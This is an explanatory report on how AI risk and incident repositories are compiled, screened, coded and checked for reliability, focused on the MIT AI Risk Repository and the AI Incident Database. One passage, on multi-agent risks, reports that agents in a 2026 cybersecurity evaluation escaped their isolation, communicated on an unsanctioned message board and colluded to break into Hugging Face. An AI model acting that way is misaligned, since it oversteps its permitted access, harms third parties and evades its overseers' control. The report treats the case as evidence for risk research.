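# How AI risk repositories are assembled and how reliable their entries are

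## What an AI risk repository holds and how its reliability is measured

An AI risk repository is a public, structured database of ways artificial intelligence (AI) could cause harm, measures that might reduce that harm, or events in which harm has already occurred. Each entry describes one risk, mitigation or event, cites a source, and has labels that let readers sort and count entries. Well-known examples include the MIT AI Risk Repository, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland compile from published lists of risks; the AI Incident Database, which collects reported harms and near harms; and the AI Incidents Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

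Such databases are useful partly because writers on AI risk do not share a vocabulary. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "privacy", which some authors use for a model leaking sensitive training data and others for freedom from government surveillance. The MIT team gathered 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks (documents that each propose a structured list of risks) and sorted them under one set of categories. A policymaker or auditor can now look up a category instead of reading 74 documents, but then relies on the people who found, copied and labelled each entry.

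### Two entries, field by field

PromptRiskDB's *Privacy Harms* is a page on an independent website that links MIT's risks to attack methods and defences. It reproduces one MIT entry:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Source | Gabriel2024 |
| ID | 24.04.02 |
| Name of the risk | Privacy Harms |
| Description | A quotation from the source, which defines these harms as "violations of an individual's or group's moral or legal right to privacy" |
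| Domain | 2. Privacy & Security |
| Subdomain | 2.1 Compromise of privacy by leaking or correctly inferring sensitive information |
| Timing | Post-deployment |

"Gabriel2024" stands for *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a 2024 paper by Iason Gabriel and colleagues. The ID starts with 24 because the paper is document 24 in MIT's list. The description is in the paper's own words and goes on to state that an AI assistant could make such harms worse by influencing users to disclose private information about themselves or others.

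MIT assigned the labels. Domain and subdomain come from its Domain Taxonomy, which sorts risks by kind of harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Timing comes from its Causal Taxonomy, which has two more fields. Entity records whether a human, an AI system or something else causes the risk, and Intent records whether the harm is an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal, or is unspecified. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks from Artificial Intelligence?* lists the remaining columns as a short reference, a risk category, a risk subcategory and the description. According to a later version of that page, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, each risk also comes with supporting quotations and page numbers so that readers can check it. Some rows have gaps. For example, the entry in PromptRiskDB's *Impacts of AI (Privacy)* has the same subdomain label as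 *Privacy Harms*, but its Entity field is marked "Not coded".

An entry in the AI Incident Database looks quite different. This one appeared on its home page in September 2026:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Incident number | 1695 |
| Incident title | "AI Medical Scribe Reportedly Added False Psychedelic-Mushroom Use Claim" to an Australian patient's record |
| Report number | 7975 |
| Report headline | "Error by AI scribe during medical appointment leaves patient devastated" |
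| Publisher | ABC, the Australian public broadcaster |
| Date shown | 18 September 2026 |
| Text | The opening of the article |

An incident is an event, and a report is an article about it. One incident can have many reports. Editors write the incident title, and they use "reportedly" to show that they are passing on ABC's account. The link to the article contains the date 14 August 2026, five weeks before the displayed date. Incident 1690, about a Kansas police lieutenant who used licence-plate readers to monitor his estranged wife, displays the date 16 September 2026 beside an article from October 2022. The displayed date is probably the day the report entered the database, and plotting incidents by it would put a 2022 case in 2026.

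### Claims in documents and reports of events

*Privacy Harms* describes harms that some authors think could happen, whereas Incident 1695 is an event that a news outlet reported. Most repositories mainly collect one type or the other, and their definitions reflect this. Slattery and colleagues define an AI risk as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" connected with developing or deploying AI. The AI Incident Database collects "alleged" harms and near harms to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated.

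Counts therefore mean different things in the two types, and neither kind of count is an estimate of how often AI causes harm. PromptRiskDB lists 76 MIT entries under subdomain 2.1, which shows how often framework authors wrote down this kind of privacy risk. These are not 76 independent judgements, because framework authors borrow from one another. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of incidents from news reports that a software pipeline labelled with MIT's subdomains, places 19.78% of incidents under lack of capability or robustness and 18.16% under cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. Those shares depend on what journalists chose to cover and how the software labelled it.

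In *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator*, Michaels, Saeri and Slattery (2026) describe a tool that sets academic coverage of AI risks beside documented incidents, and suggest that researchers look for domains with extensive coverage but few incidents. Such a gap could mean that the harm has not happened yet, that nobody reported it, or that the reports are filed under another domain. Misplaced reports are possible because each incident in MIT's data gets a single domain even though, as Michaels and colleagues point out, many span several. Some risks could hardly produce a news report. For example, 3% of MIT's frameworks mention the welfare of AI systems, and it is unclear what an incident of that sort would look like. The MIT AI Risk Initiative asks AI assistants that answer questions from its data to "distinguish reported incidents from predicted risks".

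The document database still includes some real events at second hand, since at least one of its 76 privacy entries comes from a study of real-world generative AI incidents. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) observes that many general taxonomies of AI risk grew out of the need to annotate incidents. MIT's categories instead came from documents, and other people later applied them to incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) treats the resulting mismatch between forward-looking categories and records of past events as an unsolved problem.

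### Six steps, and the error each can introduce

Every type of database requires its builders to search for material, select what qualifies, extract entries, handle duplicates, label the entries, and keep the database up to date.

The omissions from a search are rarely random. The MIT team excluded non-English documents. Incident databases rely heavily on media coverage and public submissions, so harms that affect many people slightly, or that no journalist hears of, are likely to be left out.

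Selection depends on how a repository defines an incident, and the typical error is to apply the definition inconsistently or to forget that other databases use a different one. The OECD defines an incident by harm that has occurred. The AI Incident Database also accepts near harms, and AIAAIC, a repository with more than 2,200 incidents from media coverage, accepts events that "potentially" cause harm. If a doctor had deleted the false drug claim before anyone acted on it, the case would be a candidate for the AI Incident Database but would probably fall outside the OECD's definition.

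Extraction can distort a source by dropping a qualifier, splitting one risk into three, or combining three risks into one. Slattery and colleagues guard against this by recording each risk as its authors presented it. The repository therefore inherits each source's level of detail, so a framework that divides privacy into ten subcategories contributes ten rows where another contributes one.

Deduplication can miss duplicates, which inflates the count, or merge distinct entries, which erases real differences. Incidents are especially hard to deduplicate because, as Sidhu and colleagues find, there is no settled rule on whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. Even careful readers confuse incidents with the articles that report them. An earlier version of the MIT paper credited the AI Incident Database with over 3,000 "real-world instances" of harm or near harm, but incident numbers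 had reached only 1697 by September 2026, while report numbers were close to 8,000. The figure of 3,000 almost certainly counted articles.

Coders can misclassify risks because MIT has them assign each risk to the single most relevant subdomain, although the team accepts that the domains overlap. *Privacy Harms*, for example, is in subdomain 2.1, but its description mentions assistants that influence users to disclose information, and MIT's definition of subdomain 5.1, on overreliance, includes exploiting users' trust to harvest information. A second coder could justify choosing 5.1. Since version 2, however, a single author has done both the extraction and the coding, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024), so a misreading during extraction can carry over into the label.

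Updating the taxonomy creates mismatches between versions. In the 2026 paper, subdomain 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 is fraud and scams, but MIT's website reverses the two numbers. Anyone who merges two datasets by subdomain number alone could swap fraud and weapons development without noticing. The AI Incident Database, which hosts MIT labels generated automatically through Simon Mylius's work, still describes the taxonomy as having 23 categories, one fewer than the current version.

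### Four questions behind the word "reliable"

When somebody calls a repository reliable, they may have any of four things in mind, and incident 1695 shows how far apart these are.

One question about reliability is whether an entry is faithful to its source. A checker can answer it by comparing the ABC article with the title and text in the database, which takes a few minutes and needs no expertise in AI.

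Another measure of reliability is whether a second coder would give the entry the same label. A fabricated line in a medical record could plausibly count as false or misleading information (MIT's 3.1), as a lack of capability or robustness (7.3), or as overreliance and unsafe use (5.1), whose definition covers inappropriate use of AI in critical situations. The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, though Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any of them to the full database.

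Inspecting an entry can't show how complete the collection is. To know what share of medical-scribe errors the database contains, one would need a list of all such errors, which doesn't exist.

Whether an entry is true is a separate question. Checking whether the software invented the claim about the mushrooms would require a recording of the appointment and the original transcript, and the database has neither. The claim in *Privacy Harms* is harder to check because it is about what could happen. An experiment could support or weaken it by testing whether assistants get people to reveal more than they otherwise would, but a seventy-seventh entry repeating the claim would add no evidence.

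A database can do well on one of these counts and badly on the others. For example, an editor may accurately record what a mistaken article says, and two coders may agree on how to label an event that never happened. Published tests mostly check fidelity to sources and labelling, which are the easiest to check.

### Measures of agreement and accuracy

The simplest measure of whether coders agree is the percentage of entries to which they give the same label. Its weakness is that two people who label carelessly will still agree some of the time, and if one label is very common they will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

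kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is what one would expect if each coder kept their own overall mix of labels but handed the labels out at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and negative values mean worse than chance. Take two coders who each answer yes or no to 100 entries and agree on 84 of them. In the first case each says yes 50 times, in the second 90 times:

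| | 50 yes answers each | 90 yes answers each |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 42 | 82 |
| Both say no | 42 | 2 |
| They disagree | 16 | 16 |
| Observed agreement | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.68 | 0.11 |

Each coder answered yes for 90 of the 100 entries, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, and very little of their agreement can be credited to skill. At least one coder answered no for 18 entries, but both did for only 2. Kappa depends strongly on the mix of labels, so kappas from databases with different mixes are not directly comparable. For example, if coders used 24 subdomains about equally often, chance agreement would be only about 4%, and 70% raw agreement would give a kappa of about 0.69.

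Before screening the literature, two members of the MIT team separately judged the same 23 randomly selected articles and agreed on 21 of them, or 91%. Slattery and colleagues report that percentage without correcting for chance, which matters because kappa depends on how many articles each screener accepted. If each had accepted about half, kappa would be around 0.83. If each had accepted only one article, and not the same one, they would still have agreed on 21 of 23, but kappa would be slightly below zero. The second case is more realistic, since only 91 of the 7,945 records the team screened went on to full-text reading.

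Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure, calculated as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of coders, even when some labels are missing, and can treat some disagreements as worse than others, which is useful for a scale such as severity.

Jaccard similarity measures agreement between two coders who can each give an entry several labels. It is the number of labels they share divided by the number of different labels that either of them used. If one coder gives *Privacy Harms* the labels 2.1 and 4.3, and another gives it 2.1 and 5.1, they share one label out of three, so the score is 0.33. Jaccard similarity does not correct for chance agreement.

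Three more measures compare a method's output with an answer key. Precision is the share of the items the method returned that are correct. Recall is the share of the items in the answer key that the method found. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is high only if both are high. Suppose a document contains 100 risks, and a language model extracts 60 entries, of which 45 are genuine and distinct. Precision is 0.75, recall is 0.45 and F1 is about 0.56.

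Software that identifies risks in a document is usually scored against a list made by people who read the same document. If they overlooked a risk that the software found, its correct finding is counted as an error. For incidents, no complete list exists. Researchers can measure one database's recall against another's list, but if both depend on the same newspapers, they will tend to miss the same events, and the measured recall will be too high.

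## The MIT AI Risk Repository: from 17,288 records to 1,725 risks

Slattery and colleagues published their search terms, their selection rules and how they found each document, so an outsider can follow how they built the MIT AI Risk Repository and see roughly where they excluded material.

The team wanted breadth above all. In ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*, project lead Peter Slattery worries that decision-makers who rely on incomplete overviews will "develop collective blind spots". The team's figures support his concern that overviews are incomplete. In the first version of the repository, the average framework covered seven of the 23 subdomains and none covered more than 16. In the current version, the broadest document covers 20 of 24 subdomains and the median document covers eight.

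The repository has more than doubled since its launch:

| Version | Documents | Risks | Risks per newly added document |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, 2024 | 43 | 777 | 18 |
| 2025 update | 65 | 1,612 | 38 |
| Version 4, December 2025 | 74 | 1,725 | 13 |

The middle row comes from *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, a summary of the 2025 update by the law firm Burges Salmon. The 22 frameworks added between the first two rows averaged about twice as many risks as the original 43. If they had averaged the same number as the originals, the total would have reached only about 1,175, so roughly half the growth in that period came from the new frameworks' longer lists.

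In December 2024 the MIT AI Risk Initiative planned to publish an update every quarter of 2025, but judging by the version numbers, it published only two. Slattery and colleagues published the current account of the methods in the journal *Patterns* in March 2026. In June 2026 the Initiative still reported 74 frameworks.

### Search terms and selection rules

On 4 April 2024 the team searched Scopus, a large database of academic abstracts, and seven servers that host preprints (papers that have not yet gone through peer review). A record had to be in English and contain at least one term from each of these groups in its title, abstract or keywords:

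| Group | Terms |
|---|---|
| Technology | artificial intelligence; AI; artificial general intelligence; AGI |
| Type of document | framework; review; any word starting with "taxonom" |
| Subject | risk; harm; hazard |

The accompanying text lists "overview" as another term for the type of document, but the search string omits it. The search may therefore have missed at least one important paper. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a widely cited 2023 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, entered the repository only because an expert suggested it. The string also omits "survey", and four frameworks with that word in their titles, all dated 2022 to 2024, were added through references or experts. The titles alone are weak evidence that the search missed these papers, since another term in the abstract would have been enough for a match. Anyone with the original search results could check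 whether they include these papers.

The team included documents whose main purpose was to propose a framework, taxonomy or other structured classification of AI risks. It excluded documents about a single location, industry or tool, such as the image generator DALL-E. It also excluded documents that only discussed other people's frameworks, because it wanted to take each risk from its original source. It left out book chapters, theses, commentaries, editorials and study protocols because pilot searches suggested that these would add a lot of reading and few relevant results.

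The team registered its protocol, a public plan of the review, in April 2024 and later added two more exclusion criteria. These rule out documents about a single category of risk, and documents about the sources of risk or the process of assessing it. Slattery and colleagues disclose the change and say they wanted to keep only the most relevant documents.

Late changes to the rules are less worrying here than in a study that tests a hypothesis, where they let researchers drop inconvenient results. But the MIT team's new rules are hard to apply consistently, and the final list includes some surprising documents. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*, a 2022 paper by Steimers and Schneider, has a title that seems to fall under the second exclusion, yet it was one of four "key papers" that the team used to check its screening. Lewis Hammond and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025)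 and a 2023 paper by Coghlan and Parker on harm to non-human animals each deal with one category of risk and contribute to one subdomain. Document 26, a report on a single credit-risk model, yielded no codable risks.

A second team that followed the published rules could easily arrive at a different list. Each choice may still be defensible, including the rule that limits sources to documents that discuss risks "at a high level of abstraction".

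### Screening with a model that ranks papers

The database search returned far more records than two people could comfortably read, so the team used ASReview, an open-source program for screening literature. A person marks some records as relevant or irrelevant, and the program uses those decisions to rank the rest, starting with the records it predicts are most likely to be relevant. It can update the ranking after each new decision. This method, called active learning, is meant to let people stop before they have read every record.

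Each of the two screeners began by labelling a random 1% of the search results, 264 records between them. They then worked down the ranked list, and planned to stop when they had met four conditions:

1. They had marked all four key papers as relevant.
2. They had screened at least twice the estimated number of relevant records.
3. They had screened more than 10% of the records.
4. They had found nothing relevant in the last 50 records.

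Together, these conditions are meant to achieve a recall of 95%. The team met the last three conditions but had found only three of the four key papers. The program had placed the fourth paper several thousand records further down, which Slattery and colleagues attribute to a bug in the model.

They then switched models. The original model represented each abstract by its words, giving more weight to rarer ones. The replacement used a neural network that represents the meaning of sentences, and it brought up the missing paper within its first two records. The screeners continued until another 50 records in a row were irrelevant. Finally, they rechecked records they had labelled irrelevant, using the original type of model with new training data, until 50 in a row were again irrelevant.

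Switching was the right response, and it shows why the first condition was useful, since the other three had all indicated that the work was done. A run of 50 irrelevant records is weak evidence unless the ranking is good. If 1% of the remaining records were relevant and arrived in random order, such a run would still occur about 61% of the time. Finding the four key papers is also weak evidence of high recall. The team already knew these papers, and even if they had been a random sample of all relevant papers, finding all four would be compatible with a recall as low as 47%.

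The team counted 17,288 records and read the titles and abstracts of 7,945. It left the other 9,343 unread because of the stopping rules. The caption to the paper's flow diagram splits the records into 13,171 and 4,192. The larger figure is almost certainly the number of records from the database search, because two 1% samples of it come to about 264. If so, the team read only about 29% of the search results, since it screened every record from references and experts by hand.

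One person then read the 91 full texts, and a second person checked 10% of them, or about nine. The two agreed every time, but nine agreements out of nine are compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 72%.

### How much the search missed

The paper lists the route by which each document came in:

| Route | First 43 documents | All 74 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Database search | 21 | 21 |
| Following references and citations | 13 | 13 |
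| Expert suggestions | 9 | 40 |

The database search found fewer than half of the first 43 documents. This is consistent with the 95% target, which covers only the records the search returned. Some of the shortfall was unavoidable, because at least two of the experts' nine suggestions, including the Gabriel paper on AI assistants, came out later in April 2024, after the search. Government and company reports are also often missing from Scopus and preprint servers.

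Documents added later allow a better test of how much the search missed. Of the 74 documents now in the repository, 42 date from 2023 or earlier, so they existed when the team searched. The database search found 19 of these, or 45%, and all three routes together found 34, or 81%. The eight that the first version lacked include a 2018 review of the literature on artificial general intelligence and two UK government reports on frontier AI. Both percentages are probably too high, because they leave out eligible documents that are still missing, which nobody can count. If the published table recorded every route that led to a document, and not just one, the overlap between routes would give a rough estimate of how many are missing.

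The team found 13 documents by checking what its first 21 documents cited and what cited them. This method has its own bias, because it favours work from the same area of research. It would miss a framework from a field that neither cites AI ethics research nor is cited by it.

Experts suggested every document added since the first version, and some of these experts had written documents already in the repository. Slattery and colleagues accepted 22 of 44 suggestions in the first round of additions and 9 of 78 in the next. This drop from 50% to 12% could mean that few eligible frameworks remained, that the later suggestions were more specialised, or that the team had become stricter about what counts as a new framework. Without the reasons for the 69 rejections, we can't tell these explanations apart.

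The repository covers prominent English-language frameworks well, but its completeness beyond them is unknown. A risk may be missing from it even if someone has written about it.

### Copying risks out of the documents

Five of the repository's authors extracted the first 777 risks. They refined a shared spreadsheet over several rounds of practice on randomly selected articles, then worked individually and met regularly to discuss difficult cases.

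The team kept to each source's wording, following grounded theory, a social science method that builds categories from the material and tries not to impose the researcher's ideas on it. As a result, vague sources produced vague entries. The team could not assign causes to 136 of the 1,725 entries because the sources gave too little detail, and it chose not to guess at the intended meaning.

Slattery and colleagues give an agreement figure for screening but none for extraction, and no second person repeated the extraction in full. Deciding what counts as one risk is harder than copying a sentence correctly, especially when a document discusses dangers in running prose. One careful reader might extract 10 rows from a chapter and another might extract 15.

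The coding also relied on one person per risk. According to the main text, three authors divided the risks among themselves and discussed them where needed. The supplement shows that Alexander Saeri assigned all the domain labels in the first version. He coded 100 risks, then another 100, then the remaining 577, and asked his co-authors for comments between rounds. Using a single coder probably made the labels more consistent with one another, but it also means that one person's reading of a definition could affect every count in the database. Other researchers have since tested whether different coders choose the same labels.

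### Fitting categories to the risks

The categories come from a method called best-fit framework synthesis. Researchers pick an existing framework that suits their material, sort the material into it, look for themes in whatever doesn't fit, and revise the framework to include them. They repeat this until the categories stop changing. This is quicker than building categories from scratch, but Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the starting framework acts as a "lens" that may distort what authors with other perspectives meant.

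The team did this twice because some of the frameworks it had collected explained how, when or why AI becomes dangerous, while others listed specific harms. A category such as "humans create dangerous AI by mistake" does not belong in the same list as "noisy training data".

To classify causes, the team started from a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which combines two stages (before or after deployment) with four causes (on purpose, by mistake, from the environment, or independently by the AI itself) to give eight pathways to dangerous AI. When three authors tried to use it, they found "cause" too broad because it seemed to include intent and timing, so they replaced it with "actor". An outside expert then objected that "actor" blurs the difference between an AI agent and an AI tool, since one would not call a gun an actor. The team changed the term to "entity".

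During this process the team merged some codes that users might have wanted kept separate. Early drafts had one code for risks that arise both before and after deployment and another for risks whose timing the source leaves unclear. The final version puts both under "other", which is now the timing code for 25% of risks. The energy used by generative models is coded "other" because it arises at both stages, so a reader who filters for risks before deployment will not see it.

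To classify harms, the team started from *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The team chose it because it was comprehensive and highly cited, and had already been revised several times. Its six areas of risk became the first six of MIT's seven domains, with new names and many altered subcategories. The risks that fitted worst concerned the safety and failures of AI systems themselves, so the team created a seventh domain for them.

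That seventh domain is now the largest, with 26% of all risks. Those risks would have had no proper place in the framework the team began with, so the revisions were worthwhile. The choice of starting framework also mattered. A team that began with a framework about loss of control would have had to add discrimination and misinformation later, and would probably have divided the domains differently.

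Some decisions could have gone differently. For example, lethal autonomous weapons had their own subdomain in the second draft, but the third draft removed it. They are now in subdomain 4.2 with cyberattacks and other weapons, on the reasoning that humans usually decide to use them.

Saeri had coded all 777 risks before the categories were final, so their fit to those risks is unsurprising. The later frameworks were a fairer test. They added 948 entries, and the team created only one new subdomain, for risks from several AI systems interacting. This is decent evidence that the categories are broad enough, but weaker evidence that they are the right ones, since a coder who must choose the most relevant subdomain will nearly always find something that fits.

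### What the number 1,725 counts

The team's first paper describes "777 different risks", and MIT Sloan, the university's business school, used the same phrase. Burges Salmon wrote of 1,612 "unique risk entries". Each entry has its own row, but two rows may describe the same risk, because the published methods include no step for finding or merging equivalent risks. The extraction spreadsheet, as the paper describes it, also has no field for linking them.

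One source of repetition is that the repository counts both categories and subcategories within a document as risks. The starting taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues, as MIT reproduces it, has six areas and 20 subcategories, so it could supply 26 rows even though each area consists only of its subcategories.

Some documents in the repository are earlier and later versions of the same work. These include three frameworks by Weidinger and co-authors, two versions of a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, two editions of the International AI Safety Report and two governance frameworks by Bernd Wirtz and colleagues. The team knew about the overlap. It borrowed descriptions from "near-identical risks" (the supplement's term) in the three Weidinger papers when it wrote its coding rules, but kept the rows from all three. Many other frameworks also draw on earlier ones.

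The rows can reasonably be left unmerged, because most related risks overlap without being identical. "Privacy harms", for example, includes leaks of training data and much else, so merging the two would lose detail. Keeping them separate also preserves what each author wrote. But the total then depends on how authors divide their material and how often they republish it, so it is best read as the number of categories and subcategories found in 74 documents.

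The 1,725 rows include 87 entries that the team discarded because they did not meet its definition of a risk. Two documents contributed no codable risks, so the entries come from the other 72. Only 1,480 entries have full causal labels, so that is the better figure to quote when discussing causes.

### Checking the arithmetic

Several published figures don't add up:

| Published figure | Check |
|---|---|
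| Of 1,725 entries, 1,480 coded, 136 too vague, 87 discarded | The parts add up to 1,703, so 22 entries have no explanation |
| 65 of 74 documents (85%) include risks caused by humans | 65 of 74 is 88%; the paper's table marks 63 documents, which is 85% |
| A "majority" of risks are presented as caused by AI (42%) | 42% is the largest share but not a majority |
| Authors' affiliations: 40 university, 15 industry, 18 other | The total is 73, one short of 74 |
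| 13,171 and 4,192 records | The total is 17,363, which is 75 more than 17,288 |
| About 200 new risk categories in December 2025 | The totals rose by 113 |

The last figure comes from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), which still described the repository as having 1,600 risks and 65 frameworks. Some of these gaps probably have innocent explanations. The team may have removed the 75 extra records as duplicates and later dropped or combined some of the 200 categories.

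The 22 unexplained entries are 1.3% of the total, so putting all of them in one subdomain would change its share by little more than a percentage point. In the first version the same sum was off by one, so the discrepancy seems to have grown as the team added material.

The percentage in the second row is one of nine in the same paragraph, each printed beside a count out of 74. None of the nine matches its count, with differences of one to three percentage points. These errors don't affect any conclusion about AI risk, but they suggest that somebody updated the numbers by hand, so it is safer to recalculate exact figures from the spreadsheet.

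The word "majority" is a more serious error because it hides a change in the results. In the first version, sources attributed 51% of risks to AI systems and 34% to humans. The figures are now 42% and 38%. If the older labels stayed the same, sources attributed only about 35% of the newly added risks to AI. The most common combination of causes also changed, from unintentional harm by an AI system after deployment to intentional harm by a human after deployment. Adding 31 documents was enough to reverse this finding, so it mostly reflects which documents the team had found.

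Errors can also arise in coverage of the paper. An article by MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy reported that more than 70% of frameworks mention privacy and security. The figure was 68% in the first version of the paper and is 67% in the current one. The difference is harmless here, but a policy document could cite the wrong figure as a measure of how much the frameworks agree.

### What the repository leaves out

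Slattery and colleagues excluded documents that were not in English because they lacked the resources to find and translate them. Of the 74 documents included, 55 have corresponding authors in the United States, the United Kingdom, China or Germany. The team lists no countries in Africa and only Brazil in Latin America. The 11 documents from China show that the language filter did not exclude all of that country's work, but it admitted only work available in English.

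The repository excludes documents about a single industry, so it leaves out lists of AI risks written for hospitals, banks or schools. These are often the most concrete lists available, since their authors know how people use the systems and what goes wrong. A hospital can find general categories such as overreliance in the repository, but it will need another source to learn how clinicians come to rely too much on a diagnostic tool.

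The entries also have no ratings of likelihood or severity. While the team was developing the causal categories, an expert reviewer recommended recording both because they matter so much for policy, but the team left this for future work. The sources would have helped only a little. Only 12 of the 74 explicitly define risk, though most of those definitions combine the probability of a harm with its severity or consequences. To add ratings, the MIT team would have had to make its own judgements, which conflicts with its decision to record only what the sources contain.

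Without ratings, readers may be tempted to use the number of entries as a measure of importance. Two subdomains show why that fails:

| Subdomain | Share of risks | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 Exposure to toxic content | 8% | 33% |
| 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 5% | 60% |

Toxic content has more entries, but nearly twice as many documents discuss cyberattacks and weapons. This is probably because some authors, especially those who design safety tests for chatbots, divide toxic content into many types, such as profanity, hate speech and pornography. The share of documents is a better guide to how widely authors share a concern, because each document counts only once, however many types it lists. It doesn't measure how likely a risk is.

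Only five of the 74 documents, or 7%, mention multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the independent evaluator METR (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. This is close to what the MIT team calls collusion, a multi-agent risk in which agents cooperate in unwanted ways and get around safeguards.

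Ranking risks by how many documents mention them would have put multi-agent risks second from last. Using the repository as a checklist would have worked better, because it had included a multi-agent subdomain since the 2025 update. That subdomain might easily have been missing. An expert suggested one of its five documents, the paper by Hammond and colleagues, and a strict reading of the rule against single-risk documents would have excluded it.

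AI welfare, the only subdomain with fewer documents, has little coverage because the specialist literature was left out. It appears in two documents and probably has just three entries, since the percentages in its row of the causal table are all multiples of one third. The 2026 paper cites *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a 2024 report on this subject by Robert Long and colleagues, but the report is not among the 74 documents.

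## The MIT mitigation database: what counts as one entry, and whether language models can extract it

The MIT team that compiles the risk repository also keeps a database of mitigations, which it defines as actions that reduce the likelihood or impact of a risk. For the first version, *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) extracted 831 mitigations from 13 documents and sorted 815 of them into four categories and 23 subcategories. The 2026 version has 2,206 mitigations from 47 documents.

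Mitigations are hard to count because one recommendation often contains several actions. Suppose a document advises an AI company to give outside experts access to a model, have them test it for dangerous abilities, and publish the results. Under the team's definition, one reader could correctly record this as a single mitigation under Testing & Auditing, while another could correctly record three, under Third-Party System Access, Testing & Auditing, and Risk Disclosure.

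The researchers extracted an item only if it met that definition. They used the source's name for the item, or made one up if it had none, and either copied all or part of the source's description or left the description out. Extraction is easy from a source such as the Unified Control Framework, a 2025 paper that numbers its recommendations (control 37 is "implement AI alignment validation system"). In continuous prose, the extractor has to decide where one action ends and the next begins.

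Saeri and colleagues call the 831 mitigations "distinct" but describe no step for merging duplicates, so two documents that both recommend red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) presumably supply two entries. Merging them could be a mistake, because the team found that authors use "red teaming" and "risk management" for different actions by different people.

Sixteen entries fitted none of the subcategories, including "avoiding hype", "testimonies to policymakers" and "safety culture", which is not really an action but a condition of an organisation. The other 98% fitted after the team had revised the categories three times to accommodate them. What organisations did after real AI incidents fitted less well. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) applies the taxonomy to these responses and adds four categories and nine subcategories. Some of the added responses are not mitigations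 in the usual sense, so MIT's definition of a mitigation is probably part of the reason the original taxonomy didn't cover them.

### Two documents supply 45% of the entries

The team chose the 13 documents by hand, starting with an initial set, following its references, and looking for work by well-known authors and organisations. It screened the candidates informally. Most of the documents come from the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom, and they focus on companies that develop or deploy the most capable general-purpose systems. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that regulators, purchasers, users and affected communities get less attention.

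The documents differ enormously in how many entries they supply:

| Documents | Entries | Share of 831 |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI Profile, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | 203 | 24% |
| Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety, from the UK government | 170 | 20% |
| Three documents with 80 to 87 entries each | 250 | 30% |
| Two documents with 42 and 51 entries | 93 | 11% |
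| Six documents with 10 to 28 entries each | 115 | 14% |

The NIST and UK documents together supply 373 entries, or 45%. The six shortest lists, which include the International AI Safety Report and a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, together supply 14%. The shortest, with 10 entries, is SB 1047, a California bill that never became law.

NIST's document has 20 times as many entries as California's legislation because it is a detailed guide for organisations, while the legislation is a short list of legal duties, any one of which might take a company dozens of steps to meet.

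The choice of documents matters just as much when there are only 13. Without NIST's Generative AI Profile, the database would be a quarter smaller. Another 80 entries come from one of the three documents in the middle row, a standards profile for general-purpose AI by Barrett and colleagues. It extends the same NIST risk management framework as the Generative AI Profile, so about a third of the database comes from two extensions of one framework.

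### Giving each document equal weight

The simplest summary of the database is each category's share of all entries, but this gives NIST 20 times the weight of SB 1047. A fairer measure of the 13 documents' recommendations would calculate a category's share of the entries in each document, then average the 13 shares. That calculation requires the team's spreadsheet, because the paper's tables do not show how each document's entries divide among the categories.

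The tables do show how many documents mention each subcategory, which allows a rougher version. In the last column below, each document counts once for every subcategory it mentions, however many entries it has there:

| Category | Share of entries | Share when a document counts once per subcategory |
|---|---|---|
| Governance & Oversight | 30% | 29% |
| Technical & Security | 12% | 16% |
| Operational Process | 36% | 26% |
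| Transparency & Accountability | 21% | 29% |
| Unclassified | 2% | left out |

Operational Process (testing, data handling and monitoring) drops from first place to third because 184 of its 295 entries are in two subcategories, Testing & Auditing and Data Governance, where the long lists no longer add extra weight. Transparency & Accountability gains the most.

The rougher measure has its own bias, because a category with more subcategories can collect more mentions. Technical & Security has four subcategories and Governance & Oversight has seven. Dividing by the number of subcategories removes most of the gap. The average technical subcategory appears in 7.3 documents and the average governance subcategory in 7.7. Twelve of the 13 documents recommend some technical safeguards, though someone who saw only the 12% might conclude that the documents neglect them.

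The differences are larger for individual subcategories. Data Governance has 57 entries, the third most, and Whistleblower Reporting & Protection has 10, among the fewest, yet each appears in seven documents. Incident Reporting has only 30 entries but appears in 11 documents.

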